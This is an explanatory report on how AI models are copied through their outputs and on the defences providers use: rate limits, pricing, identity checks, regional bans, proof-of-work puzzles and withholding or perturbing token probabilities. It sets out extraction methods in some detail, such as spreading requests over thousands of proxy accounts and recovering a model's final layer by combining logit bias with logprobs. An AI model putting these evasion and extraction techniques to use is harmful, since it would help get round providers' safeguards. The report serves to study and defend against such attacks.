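# Product-level defences against copying AI models through their outputs

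## How models are copied through their outputs, and what a provider can change

Distillation means training one AI model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). AI developers routinely use it to turn their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Outsiders can do it too, because anyone who can send requests to a model can keep the answers and train on them without access to the teacher's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Distillation without the permission of the teacher's owner is called extraction, and American companies have accused Chinese developers of it since early 2025.

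Companies that sell access to AI models can change their products to make the models harder to copy. They can limit how much a customer can ask, withhold some of the numbers and text a model produces, check requests for signs of copying, or alter answers so that a model trained on them learns less. All of these defences make the product worse in some way for ordinary customers, and attackers can adapt to them.

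### From a prompt to a trained student

To copy a model through its outputs, someone collects prompts (maths problems, programming tasks, customers' questions) and sends them to the teacher, the model being copied. They usually do this through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. Each prompt and its response form a training pair. They then fine-tune an existing model on these pairs, which means training it further to produce similar responses.

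During fine-tuning the student goes through the teacher's response one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position the training procedure adjusts the student so that the teacher's next token becomes more probable. For a prompt $x$ and a response of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, it lowers the loss

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $p_S$ is the probability that the student assigns.

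"Distillation" once had a narrower meaning, which *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) traces to work by Geoffrey Hinton and others in 2015. In that sense, a student model learns to match the teacher model's whole probability distribution, not just the token the teacher picked. If the teacher writes "sofa", the text shows only that word, while the distribution would also show that "couch" was nearly as likely and "river" was not. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that commercial APIs do not expose enough information for this. Outsiders today do something closer to training on synthetic data, which is text that a model wrote and a developer collected.

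The teacher can also help with reinforcement learning, in which the student tries tasks and receives a reward for good results. The teacher can write the tasks or grade the attempts, but the student has to make the attempts itself. Lambert notes that generating them takes most of the computing power that reinforcement learning needs.

Reasoning models write out a long working text, the reasoning trace, before they answer. The trace is much better training material for a student than the answer alone. An answer of "42" provides one or two tokens to learn from and doesn't show how the teacher reached it, while the trace may provide thousands, with every intermediate step a target for training. Libon and colleagues write that the student learns how to decompose the problem as well as what to answer. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that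 the data would be very hard to train on without the reasoning tokens. He also thinks this kind of training explains why some Chinese models introduce themselves as Claude, Anthropic's model, since the student learns clusters of tokens that recur in the teacher's text, including the teacher's name.

### With permission and without

Distillation works the same way whether or not the teacher's owner agrees to it. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, counts distillation as authorised when it happens inside one company or under a permissive licence from the maker of an open model. A company that distils its own model has the advantage of full access to the teacher, including its internal activations.

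Licences can leave an American developer free to train on a Chinese model's outputs but not on those of American models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* gives the case of Thinking Machines, an American developer that lawfully used text generated by the Chinese open model Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its own model, Inkling. Doing the same with outputs from GPT or Claude would have broken their terms. Such terms have barred training for competing purposes for years, though Lambert knows of no action against any of the smaller model builders.

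A provider cannot tell from a request alone whether the use is permitted. A company may ask a model to grade answers and explain the grades to test its own product or to train a rival model. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that every extraction method it describes also has benign uses. A provider that acts on suspicion will therefore sometimes produce a false positive, a legitimate request or account that it wrongly treats as extraction.

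### The campaigns of 2026

The most detailed public account of extraction comes from Anthropic, which says it was a target. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, accused three Chinese developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Developer | Exchanges | What the requests sought |
|---|---|---|
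| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning on varied tasks; grading against rubrics, usable as a reward in reinforcement learning; versions of politically sensitive queries that would pass censorship |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents; coding and data analysis; agents that operate a computer; computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding by agents; use and coordination of tools |

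MiniMax accounts for about four fifths of the total. Spread over all the accounts, the exchanges come to only about 700 each.

Two of the campaigns targeted Claude's reasoning. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out reasoning for existing answers, and Moonshot, in a later phase, tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

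Anthropic attributes the campaigns "with high confidence", based on network addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies. Outsiders cannot check those records. Anthropic also has its own interests at stake, because it competes with all three companies and supports export controls on advanced chips, and it cites the campaigns as an argument for those controls.

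On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI made a broader accusation in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). WaterISAC's *Joint Advisory* (2026), a notice from the water sector's security network, lists it as AA26-251A. The agencies add Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies already named, and GPT, Gemini and Grok to the models allegedly copied. They say the campaigns have involved billions of tokens across millions of requests since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

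They also recommend that companies detect suspicious prompts, accounts and networks, share what they find with each other, and subtly alter their responses to suspected extractors so that copying is less useful. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, finds the last of these the most striking because the provider would not tell the user about the change.

### How much the copying contributes

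The NSA, CISA and FBI say that extraction is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development strategy, and that it shortens their timelines and cuts their costs. The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the extracted data. Anthropic makes a weaker claim, that these companies' advances depend "in significant part" on American models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in an April 2026 memo that as detection improves, developers who build on such "fragile foundations" should have little confidence in their own models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) quotes the memo.

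Working from Anthropic's own numbers, Lambert doubts that the effect is so large. He considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible, hardly more than an experiment. For Moonshot and MiniMax, he assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens. (At the same length per exchange, DeepSeek's share would be about 1.5 to 4 billion.) The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3 held 20 billion. Lambert accepts that the Moonshot and MiniMax data could meaningfully improve a model, but he still would not call it a crucial factor.

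Lambert's reasons concern what happens after the outputs are collected. Outputs from a given teacher sometimes make a student worse, for reasons that researchers have trouble predicting, and the strongest model is often not the best teacher. A first round of fine-tuning, on about a million prompts, is only the start of a long process of filtering, further data generation and reinforcement learning. As developers have scaled up the reinforcement learning, copied text has contributed a smaller share of the final performance. Lambert expects extraction to help most in a new domain, where the student's developer has nothing to start from.

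The 2026 post *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* also argues that text from frontier models is a very good way to get a student model's reasoning started, but far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *why do some chinese ai labs distill* predicts that a complete cut-off would set Chinese labs back temporarily, and would hurt independent companies more than large ones with their own data.

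The two sides disagree most directly about Kimi K3, a Moonshot model. The agencies state that Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train it. Lambert had written that, given the timing, Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3 as a teacher. In July, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) had already reported researchers' complaints that nobody had produced evidence. In their account of Moonshot, the agencies give neither an amount nor a date for the Fable 5 data, so they do not answer the objection about timing.

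The advisory's account of DeepSeek also has a problem with dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Neither model was public before August 2025. R1 came out in January 2025, so the original version could not have drawn on them, though later versions of V3 could have. This does not refute the charge of extraction, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory for which data went into which model.

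The claim that some extraction happens seems well supported. News Made Clear's *Chinese developers use US AI models to train domestic systems, Reuters reports* (2026) summarises a November 2026 Reuters review, which found Chinese developers training smaller systems on the outputs of American models but left open how common this is and how much it matters. Counts of exchanges cannot settle how much it matters, because they measure the data collected rather than the student model's improvement. Anthropic's counts also cover only the traffic that Anthropic noticed on its own service. A proper test would train the same student model with and without the extracted data, but the companies able to run it have little reason to publish the result.

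Defences may be worth having even on the sceptical view. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, list distillation beside smuggled chips and espionage among the things Chinese developers get from the United States. They single it out because its influence is "plausibly significant" relative to how fixable it is. If Lambert is right, though, a modest set of good examples is enough to give a model abilities in a new domain, so a defence has to work against fairly small leaks and would delay copying rather than prevent it.

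### One text, two readers

Alongside its disclosure, Anthropic announced that it was developing safeguards to "reduce the efficacy of model outputs for illicit distillation" without "degrading the experience ...". Most product-level defences have some version of this goal.

Keeping outputs useful to customers conflicts with making them less useful to extractors, because both receive the same text. Customers pay for correct, complete and well-explained answers, which also make good training data when paired with their prompts. The conflict is clearest in output perturbation, which means changing a model's outputs to make them less useful as training data while keeping them useful to readers.

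Libon and colleagues found a way to put a number on it. Suppose that a perturbation makes the teacher wrong more often. A customer who needs a right answer asks again. So can the attacker, who sees the same outputs and has no reason to be less persistent. If the attacker holds $D$ prompts, and a customer would need $N$ tries on average to get a right answer, then a fair test of the defence should allow the attacker at least

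$$Q = D \times N$$

requests. They call this the matched-utility budget. With invented numbers: an attacker has 10,000 prompts, and the defence lowers the teacher's accuracy to 80 per cent. If every try has the same independent chance of success, $N$ is 1/0.8, or 1.25, and the attacker gets 12,500 requests. Lower the accuracy to 50 per cent and the attacker gets 20,000. A provider that turns up the perturbation to hurt the student therefore also hurts its customers, and by doing so justifies a more persistent attacker. When Libon and colleagues tried this budget against one published defence, the student regained nearly all of its lost accuracy at the stronger settings they examined.

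The argument depends on the attacker being able to recognise a right answer. That is easy for the school mathematics in the experiment but much harder for a legal memo.

A provider can restrict more where customers and extractors want different things. Few customers need a million answers on one narrow subject. Many can do without the reasoning trace, which is very useful for training the student model, and most never look at token probabilities, the numbers that a model assigns to each possible next piece of text. Some accounts also look suspicious. None of these differences reliably separates customers from extractors, because some honest customers request enormous volumes of output and others need the reasoning to find out why their software failed.

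### Describing the attacker

Whether a defence works depends on the attacker, and Libon and colleagues criticise research on output perturbation for mostly not stating which kind of attacker it assumes. The tests they reviewed in effect assume a passive attacker, who sends each prompt once and trains on the outputs exactly as received. An adaptive attacker responds to the defence, for example by filtering the data, resending prompts or training further. To make such assumptions explicit, Libon and colleagues describe an attacker by three components, $(Q, D, P)$.

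$Q$ is the query budget, the total number of requests the attacker can make to the teacher. The attacker's money, the provider's quotas and the provider's success in closing accounts all limit it. $D$ is the data budget, the number of distinct prompts the attacker has. The two can easily differ, though earlier work tended to treat them as one number. If $Q$ is larger than $D$, the attacker can repeat the prompts that went wrong, and if it is smaller, the attacker has to choose which prompts to send. Good prompts are expensive to produce in quantity, and Lambert reports that finding them is now often the hardest part of building a fine-tuning set.

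$P$, the interface profile, describes what the API accepts, what the provider does to the output, and what the API returns. The API accepts a prompt, and may also accept settings that control randomness, a multi-turn conversation, or a prefill, which lets the customer write the first words of the model's response. The provider may then filter, shorten or summarise the output. The API returns text, perhaps with token probabilities or a record of the tools the model used. Profiles change over time. For instance, Anthropic removed prefill from Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 onwards, while DeepSeek still offers it. A result obtained under one profile may not hold if even one component changes.

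This scheme treats everything the attacker does after obtaining the outputs, including filtering, cleaning and training, as free. This favours the attacker, since training a large model is expensive. But it fits the provider's position, because a provider can control only what leaves its servers.

Most of the measures that providers use limit how much a copier can collect, change what the API returns, or restrict what it accepts. Volume limits, pricing and access restrictions reduce $Q$. Withholding token probabilities closes an output channel. Showing a reasoning summary instead of the full trace is a form of processing before delivery. Some providers also give the customer's software an encrypted reasoning block, which contains the hidden trace, to send back with later requests. Binding that block to one conversation, model or account restricts what the API will accept as input. Screening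 can stop a single response, and it can reduce $Q$ if the provider closes an account as a result. Rewording changes the text itself, which is the one output channel that a provider cannot close.

The provider has little control over $D$, because attackers bring their own prompts. They can also have the teacher write prompts, which uses $Q$ to enlarge $D$. Anthropic, for example, reports requests meant to produce tens of thousands of unique tasks for reinforcement learning.

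The scheme fits least well when a provider gives suspected extractors different outputs from everyone else. There is then no single profile to write down, because the outputs depend on what the provider believes about the account. The attacker must also find out which version it is receiving. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Chinese developers already run quality checks on the outputs they collect to detect such countermeasures.

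## Limits on volume, price and access

Volume limits, prices and access restrictions each depend on a unit the provider can count, such as a request, a token, an account, a person or a company. Extractors usually respond by spreading their requests across more units than the provider can link together.

### What a limit counts

Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API* describes limits on requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute. A customer who exceeds any of them gets an error message and is told how long to wait. The limits apply to a whole organisation and rise as it moves through the Start, Build and Scale tiers. Anthropic's *Rate limits* adds that each class of model has its own limits, and that a sharp rise in an organisation's usage can trigger a separate "acceleration limit". For customers who buy Claude through Amazon's cloud, the entry-tier limits apply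 to each workspace rather than to the whole organisation, according to AWS's *Rate limits and quotas*.

In 2025 Anthropic said these limits were meant to reduce accidental overspending and share capacity fairly among users. It did not design them to prevent extraction. At that time it also capped monthly spending, from $100 on the lowest tier to $5,000 on the highest standard tier.

Price deters extractors only in proportion to the volume they extract. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, and using Lambert's lower estimate of 10,000 tokens per exchange, each exchange would cost 10 cents. A thousand exchanges would cost $100, and the 16 million exchanges of the February campaigns would cost $1.6 million, less than a third of even DeepSeek's disputed figure for its training cost.

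Flat-rate subscriptions weaken the deterrent further, because a heavy user can get far more tokens from them than the same money would buy at per-token prices. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese developers buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them across teams. The agencies advise providers to compare each subscription with its usage, and to look for new accounts that run at maximum usage from the start.

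### Who may buy

OpenAI began to ask API customers for identity documents in April 2025. *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs* (Gülen, 2025) reported that the stated aim was the safe use of advanced models. In the forum thread *Need verification for o3 streaming despite being Tier 5?*, a customer quoted OpenAI's help text from that spring, which promised verified organisations access to streaming (text that appears as the model writes it) and reasoning summaries for the reasoning model o3. Customers on the lower spending tiers could not use o3 at all without verification, according to a user's list in *OpenAI Non-Announcement*. Reserving the summaries for verified customers would make sense as a defence against extraction, though OpenAI's stated reason was broader.

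Under the current rules in *API Organization Verification*, OpenAI can require business records, a government-issued ID with a selfie, or both before it gives access to certain products, features or models. Each person can verify only one account or organisation. This rule matters most against extractors, because they need another person for each extra account they verify.

Anthropic checks identities more selectively. Signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, can trigger a check, according to its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026). Anthropic bans accounts that fail. It had already tightened verification in February for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it said were the routes that fraudsters exploited most.

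The companies also restrict access by region in different ways. Anthropic refuses to sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, citing national security. Since September 2025, according to Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, it has excluded any entity more than half owned by companies based in unsupported regions. OpenAI and Google give more weight to the buyer's location. Both confirmed that they serve Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of Financial Times reporting. OpenAI said it bars direct access from China but allows some companies with Chinese backing to use its services from permitted countries. The article gives no explanation from Google. American export rules did not cover Singapore, so the sales were legal.

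The strictest access limit is not to sell a model to the public, though this also keeps out nearly all honest customers. Every attack that Anthropic describes in its September report targeted a generally available model, and it had observed no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public cannot use. This is the clearest sign in Anthropic's data that restricting access works, although the company can report only the attempts it notices.

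### How little each account has to send

The February campaigns made 16 million exchanges through 24,000 accounts, an average of about 667 per account. A programmer using a coding agent can pass that number within days, because the agent sends a new request whenever it reads a file or runs a test. A quota low enough to stop the average fraudulent account would therefore cut off many of the provider's best customers.

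Later campaigns look much the same. The first row below uses figures that Anthropic gave two US senators in June, as 台灣產經新聞網 reports them. The other rows use figures from Anthropic's September report.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | about 25,000 | 1,152 | 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | about 860 | about 860 |
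| Zhipu (Z.AI), ten days | 770,609 | 273 | about 2,820 | about 280 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | about 270 | 13 |
| Moonshot, ten days | nearly 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 | 6 |

Even on Alibaba's busiest day, the average account sent one request every 100 seconds, so a limit of one request per minute would not have blocked it. An ordinary quota may well catch the busiest accounts, but an extractor can move their traffic to quieter ones.

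Some useful training sets are also very small. s1, a reasoning model from early 2025, is an open Qwen model fine-tuned on only 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini. It beat OpenAI's o1-preview on some competition mathematics. Two accounts could collect a set of that size at 667 exchanges each. At the rate of Alibaba's busiest day, collecting it would take about half a minute.

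Researchers still work with request budgets of this size. *Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) tested copying GPT-4.1's medical, financial and legal knowledge into a small open model with 100 to 2,000 requests, and treated 2,000 as a high budget. Anthropic says that in its own experiments distillation gave "significant uplift" in coding, agentic work and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the campaigns harvested, but it does not say how many fewer.

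These results do not show that a thousand exchanges can reproduce a frontier model. The Qwen model behind s1 was already good at mathematics, and the examples probably taught it to reason at greater length with what it already knew. Lambert put a first round of general fine-tuning at about a million prompts, which would take about 1,500 accounts at the February average. Volume limits can therefore hinder broad copying, but they hardly matter for a narrow skill because it needs so little data.

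### Networks of replaceable accounts

Extractors usually buy access from proxy services, which Chinese developers call transfer stations, rather than open all these accounts themselves. The operator keeps a pool of accounts on an overseas server, forwards customers' requests through them and returns the answers. The AI provider sees the server's address and the pooled account, but not the person who wrote the request.

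This business is large and scattered. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security firm Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 such relay servers in eight days of scanning data, and that its count later passed 80,000. The first 10,867 were on 457 different networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11 per cent of them, so a provider that persuaded the largest host to act would still face nearly nine tenths of them.

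One relay can use thousands of accounts. Anthropic describes a proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, across Anthropic's API and other companies' cloud platforms, and replaced each account that Anthropic banned. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool, where some accounts also appeared to carry requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

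Qian attributes this resilience to a division of labour. Some merchants register accounts in bulk, others supply phone numbers or payment cards, others run the relays, and resellers find the customers. Almost nobody owns the whole chain, so the suppliers survive when a provider shuts down one operator. In response to identity checks, agents now recruit people in poorer countries to pass them in person. Qian cites a precedent in the black market around Worldcoin, a project that registers people by scanning their irises, where scans sold for under $30. If each verified Claude account required a $30 identity, 24,000 accounts would cost an extra $720,000, and the two accounts needed for a dataset like s1's would cost an extra $60.

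Transfer stations also sell access cheaply, typically at 70 to 90 per cent below the official price. Operators collect free trial credits, resell unused quota and divide one subscription among several users. Willison (2026) adds stolen credit cards and chargebacks, in which the buyer gets the bank to reverse a payment after using the service. Extractors may therefore pay less per token than honest customers. Enforcement has not forced the trade into hiding. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes resellers who work in a Beijing office building and advertise openly.

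Some extractors do not have to send requests themselves, because a relay operator can store every prompt and answer that passes through its server and sell the records. Qian found Chinese developers who said this was happening, but could not verify how systematic it was. In its September report, Anthropic names SenseTime as a buyer and accuses MiniMax of running a proxy service through a shell company to collect the exchanges of the service's users. A quota on SenseTime's own accounts would not stop it from buying transcripts that thousands of other people generated.

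### Treating a group as one customer

To limit an extractor with thousands of accounts, a provider would have to add up the accounts' usage and apply a single quota to the total. Anthropic does something similar when it enforces its rules: it tries to trace suspicious proxy accounts to one organisation and then act against all of them together. In DeepSeek's case, the clues were identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

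Detecting coordinated accounts in real time is much harder, because a rate limiter has to decide on each request as it arrives. It can read one account's counter instantly, but coordinated timing only becomes visible after many requests, and a new account has no history to compare. At Alibaba's peak rate, each hour of delay would have let through another 125,000 exchanges. Even within one service, an extractor can delay detection by splitting a fixed query budget across independent sessions. Dai and Dong found this with their own detector, which becomes more likely to flag a session the longer it runs.

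The network of 20,000 accounts also mixed its extraction requests with those of unrelated customers, so requests that share an address or account may not share a purpose. Legitimate aggregators, which resell many companies' models through one interface, send unrelated customers' requests through the same servers too. A provider that links accounts too readily will limit unrelated customers as if they were one, but waiting for strong evidence gives the extractor time to finish.

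Traffic volume alone isn't enough to identify copying either. Team Cymru found 17 relays that sent traffic straight to Anthropic's API, uploading 58 times as much data as they downloaded. The researchers considered this consistent with automated, large-scale querying, but they could not see the prompts or responses. Ordinary programming could look similar, because coding agents often resend a long conversation and several files to get back a few lines.

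No single company sees all of a campaign. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Chinese developers spread their requests over several AI providers, cloud platforms and aggregators, and their software automatically switches to another route when one is blocked. The agencies want the companies to correlate activity across all of these. To enforce a group quota across companies, competitors would have to share customer information within seconds.

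### Charging in computation

*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) proposes that the customer's software spend computing time on a puzzle before the server releases an answer. The software must find an ending for a given string of characters so that a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length string of seemingly random bits, produces a result that starts with $k$ zeros. The only practical method is trial and error, which takes $2^k$ attempts on average, so each additional zero doubles the customer's work. The server can check the solution with a single attempt, however many zeros it requires.

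The difficulty depends on how much the customer's queries reveal. To estimate this, the provider trains a set of models on separate parts of its data and has them vote on each query. If they agree, the answer reveals little about the training data. If they are split, it reveals more. The provider adds up these costs for each customer and compares the sum with what an ordinary customer would have reached after the same number of queries. For a difference of $x$, the required computing time grows as

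$$f(x) = a^x$$

with $a = 1.0075$ in the experiments. A customer whose queries look typical stays near the baseline, while the work for an unusual one grows exponentially.

Dziedzic and colleagues tested the method on models that classify images. They measured the total time to get all the answers, in seconds, without and with the puzzles:

| Image set | Ordinary user | Attacker with unrelated images | Attacker with images of the right kind |
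|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 73.6 → 83.9 | 73.6 → 21,283 | 58.9 → 67.1 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 833 → 859 | 833 → 33,413 | 278 → 286 |
| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | 148 → 182 | 148 → 23,921 | 132 → 163 |

Ordinary users waited 3 to 23 per cent longer, while attackers with unrelated images needed 40 to 289 times as long. But attackers with relevant images had almost exactly the same added wait as ordinary users, and their copies were the most accurate in the table, at 99.5, 97.2 and 91.7 per cent.

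That exception is a serious problem for language models, because today's extractors have realistic prompts. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi fed their own users' conversations into Claude, and those would presumably score as typical on any such measure. The 21,283 seconds for MNIST are also only about six hours of computing, which costs very little on a rented processor. The voting scheme used 50 to 250 separately trained models, which is feasible for small image classifiers but hardly for frontier language models.

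The method as tested also keeps its totals per user, so it has the same weakness as a quota when someone uses multiple accounts. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest pricing each query on its own, so that splitting the work over many accounts would give no advantage, but they leave testing this to future work.

### What honest customers pay

Volume limits affect heavy users first. A company that launches a popular product may hit Anthropic's acceleration limit because its usage rises quickly. Anthropic says the company can request a higher allowance once it uses at least half of its current one. It can also negotiate custom limits with the sales team.

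Identity checks cause more resentment. In OpenAI's forum, a customer who spent $300 a month on the API objected to losing access to features. Others, in *Why can non-verified organisations use GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, but not stream them?*, thought that OpenAI asked for too much personal information and wanted a public explanation. *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, by a long-time customer, reports that the company refused access even after its contractor had confirmed a valid ID, and would not give a reason or allow another try. OpenAI states that nobody can manually override a result and that it gives no further details about individual decisions, although refused customers keep the access they already had. These individual complaints don't show how often OpenAI wrongly refuses legitimate customers. Anthropic applies additional checks to researchers and students because fraudsters abused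 the programmes meant for them.

Customers in excluded regions lose the most. WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* quotes academics and engineers there who prefer Claude to Chinese models for writing code. Qian finds that the customers of transfer stations include professors, students and hobbyists. The operators may read and sell everything these customers send, and the customers cannot be sure which model answers. When researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany audited 17 proxies, a model sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37 per cent on a medical benchmark, against 84 per cent for the official version. The regional ban also helps extractors by sending ordinary users to the same transfer stations, where their requests hide the extraction and their transcripts can be sold as training data.

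## Withholding or altering token probabilities

Besides limiting how many answers an extractor can collect, a provider can limit how much each answer reveals. Some APIs return token probabilities along with the text, usually as logarithms (logprobs) and only for a few tokens in the model's vocabulary.

### What the numbers reveal

Suppose a model has to continue the sentence "She fell asleep on the". The first row of this table gives invented probabilities for four possible next words, and the other rows give what a customer would receive under each defence.

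| What the API returns | sofa | couch | bench | river |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full probabilities | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.0001 |
| Rounded to one decimal | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Top two only | 0.56 | 0.39 | – | – |
| With false probability added to "river" | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Text only | "sofa" | – | – | – |

A single request for the full list gives a student all four probabilities. With text only, the student's developer would have to estimate them by sending the same prompt many times and counting the answers. After 100 requests, the estimate for "sofa" would typically be off by about five percentage points, and "river" would come up only about once in 10,000 requests. A single "sofa" also doesn't show whether the model gave that word a probability of 56 or 99 per cent.

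### Rounding

Confidence values can reveal enough to copy a simple model completely. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) tested services from Amazon and BigML that let customers train small models and query them online. The services returned a confidence value with each predicted label. The researchers trained models in their own accounts, then copied them through the public interface.

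Some of these models used logistic regression, which multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and turns the sum into a probability. For an input $x$, weights $w$ and a constant $\beta$, the confidence $p$ satisfies

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + \beta$$

Each answer therefore gives one linear equation in the unknown weights. A model with $d$ features has $d+1$ unknowns, so $d+1$ answers are normally enough to solve for all of them. With one feature, for example, a confidence of 27 per cent at $x=0$ means that $\beta$ is about −1, and 73 per cent at $x=1$ then means that $w$ is about 2. On Amazon's service, an attack copied a digit classifier in 70 seconds with 650 queries, and the copy agreed with the original on every input tested.

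Rounding makes these equations inexact. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimal places did nothing to protect models with several classes. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it still worked far better than one that used labels alone. Rounding protected some decision trees better, because the attack on trees used exact confidence values to tell the branches apart.

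Returning only the label instead of probabilities raised the number of queries needed to copy a model by a factor of up to 100. Copying linear models was still affordable, but copying a small neural network took about 108,000 queries, and the researchers doubted that this would be cheaper than paying for the service.

### Returning only the top few

Nobody can solve for all the weights of a large language model this way, because most of its layers are not linear. But the last layer is linear, and in 2024 two research teams independently recovered information about it from commercial APIs that returned only the few most probable tokens.

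A language model condenses the text so far into a list of $h$ numbers, the hidden state $g$. It then multiplies this by a matrix $W$, which has one row for each of the $l$ tokens in the vocabulary:

$$z = W g$$

The results $z$ are scores called logits, which a standard formula turns into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state. Meta's open LLaMA models, for instance, have vocabularies of 32,000 tokens and hidden states of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers. Every possible $z$ is a weighted sum of the $h$ columns of $W$, so all outputs lie in an $h$-dimensional subspace of the $l$-dimensional space.

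For example, a toy model might have three tokens and a hidden state of one number. If $W$ is $(1, 2, -1)$, every output is a multiple of $W$, such as $(3, 6, -3)$, so all outputs lie on one line. Anyone who collects a few outputs can see from the line that $h$ is 1, and the line's direction gives $W$ up to scale.

The same holds in higher dimensions. Put $n$ outputs side by side in a matrix $Q$, and the corresponding hidden states in a matrix $H$. Then

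$$Q = W H, \qquad \operatorname{rank}(Q) \le h$$

The rank counts how many of the outputs are linearly independent. It grows with each new output until it reaches $h$, the model's width. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) confirmed this on the open model Pythia 1.4B, where the rank levelled off at the true width of 2,048. The collected outputs also give the final layer, $W$, in a different coordinate system, as $WG$, where $G$ is an unknown $h \times h$ matrix.

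No commercial API returned complete output vectors, but several let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens through a setting called logit bias. Developers use this setting to steer what a model writes, but customers could also use it to bring any token into the top five and read its probability. They could then combine the truncated lists to recover the full vector.

Carlini and colleagues tried this on OpenAI's models with the company's permission. These were the results and their costs:

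| Model | Width recovered | Cost of the width | Cost of the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | correct, unpublished | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | correct, unpublished | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed the widths and asked the researchers not to publish those of the two newer models. The other team's paper, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024), estimates that gpt-3.5-turbo has a width of about 4,096.

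The attack recovers only the model's final layer, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it to the next. That layer cannot write text or solve problems on its own, so ordinary distillation is much more useful to anyone who wants the model's abilities. However, the layer's width gives a competitor a clue to the whole model's size, which OpenAI and Google treat as a trade secret.

Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing. OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive, with measures like those the paper suggests. One such measure, refusing requests that use logit bias and logprobs together, makes the attack about ten times as expensive but does not stop it, because logit bias alone still reveals the scores through the model's choice of token. OpenAI had taken a similar step in 2023, when it stopped returning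 logprobs for the customer's prompt.

Removing logit bias would stop every version of the attack in the paper, but developers could no longer use it to constrain a model's output. A provider could also disguise a model's width by adding random dimensions to the final layer. The researchers used this method to make a version of GPT-2 that is 768 numbers wide look 1,024 wide.

### Adding noise

Adding random noise to the probabilities is a weak defence, because a customer who sends the same request 100 times and averages the answers reduces the noise by a factor of ten. A provider can prevent this by always giving the same answer to the same request. Attackers on image classifiers then average the answers for slightly altered copies of each image, which *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) calls the smoothing attack.

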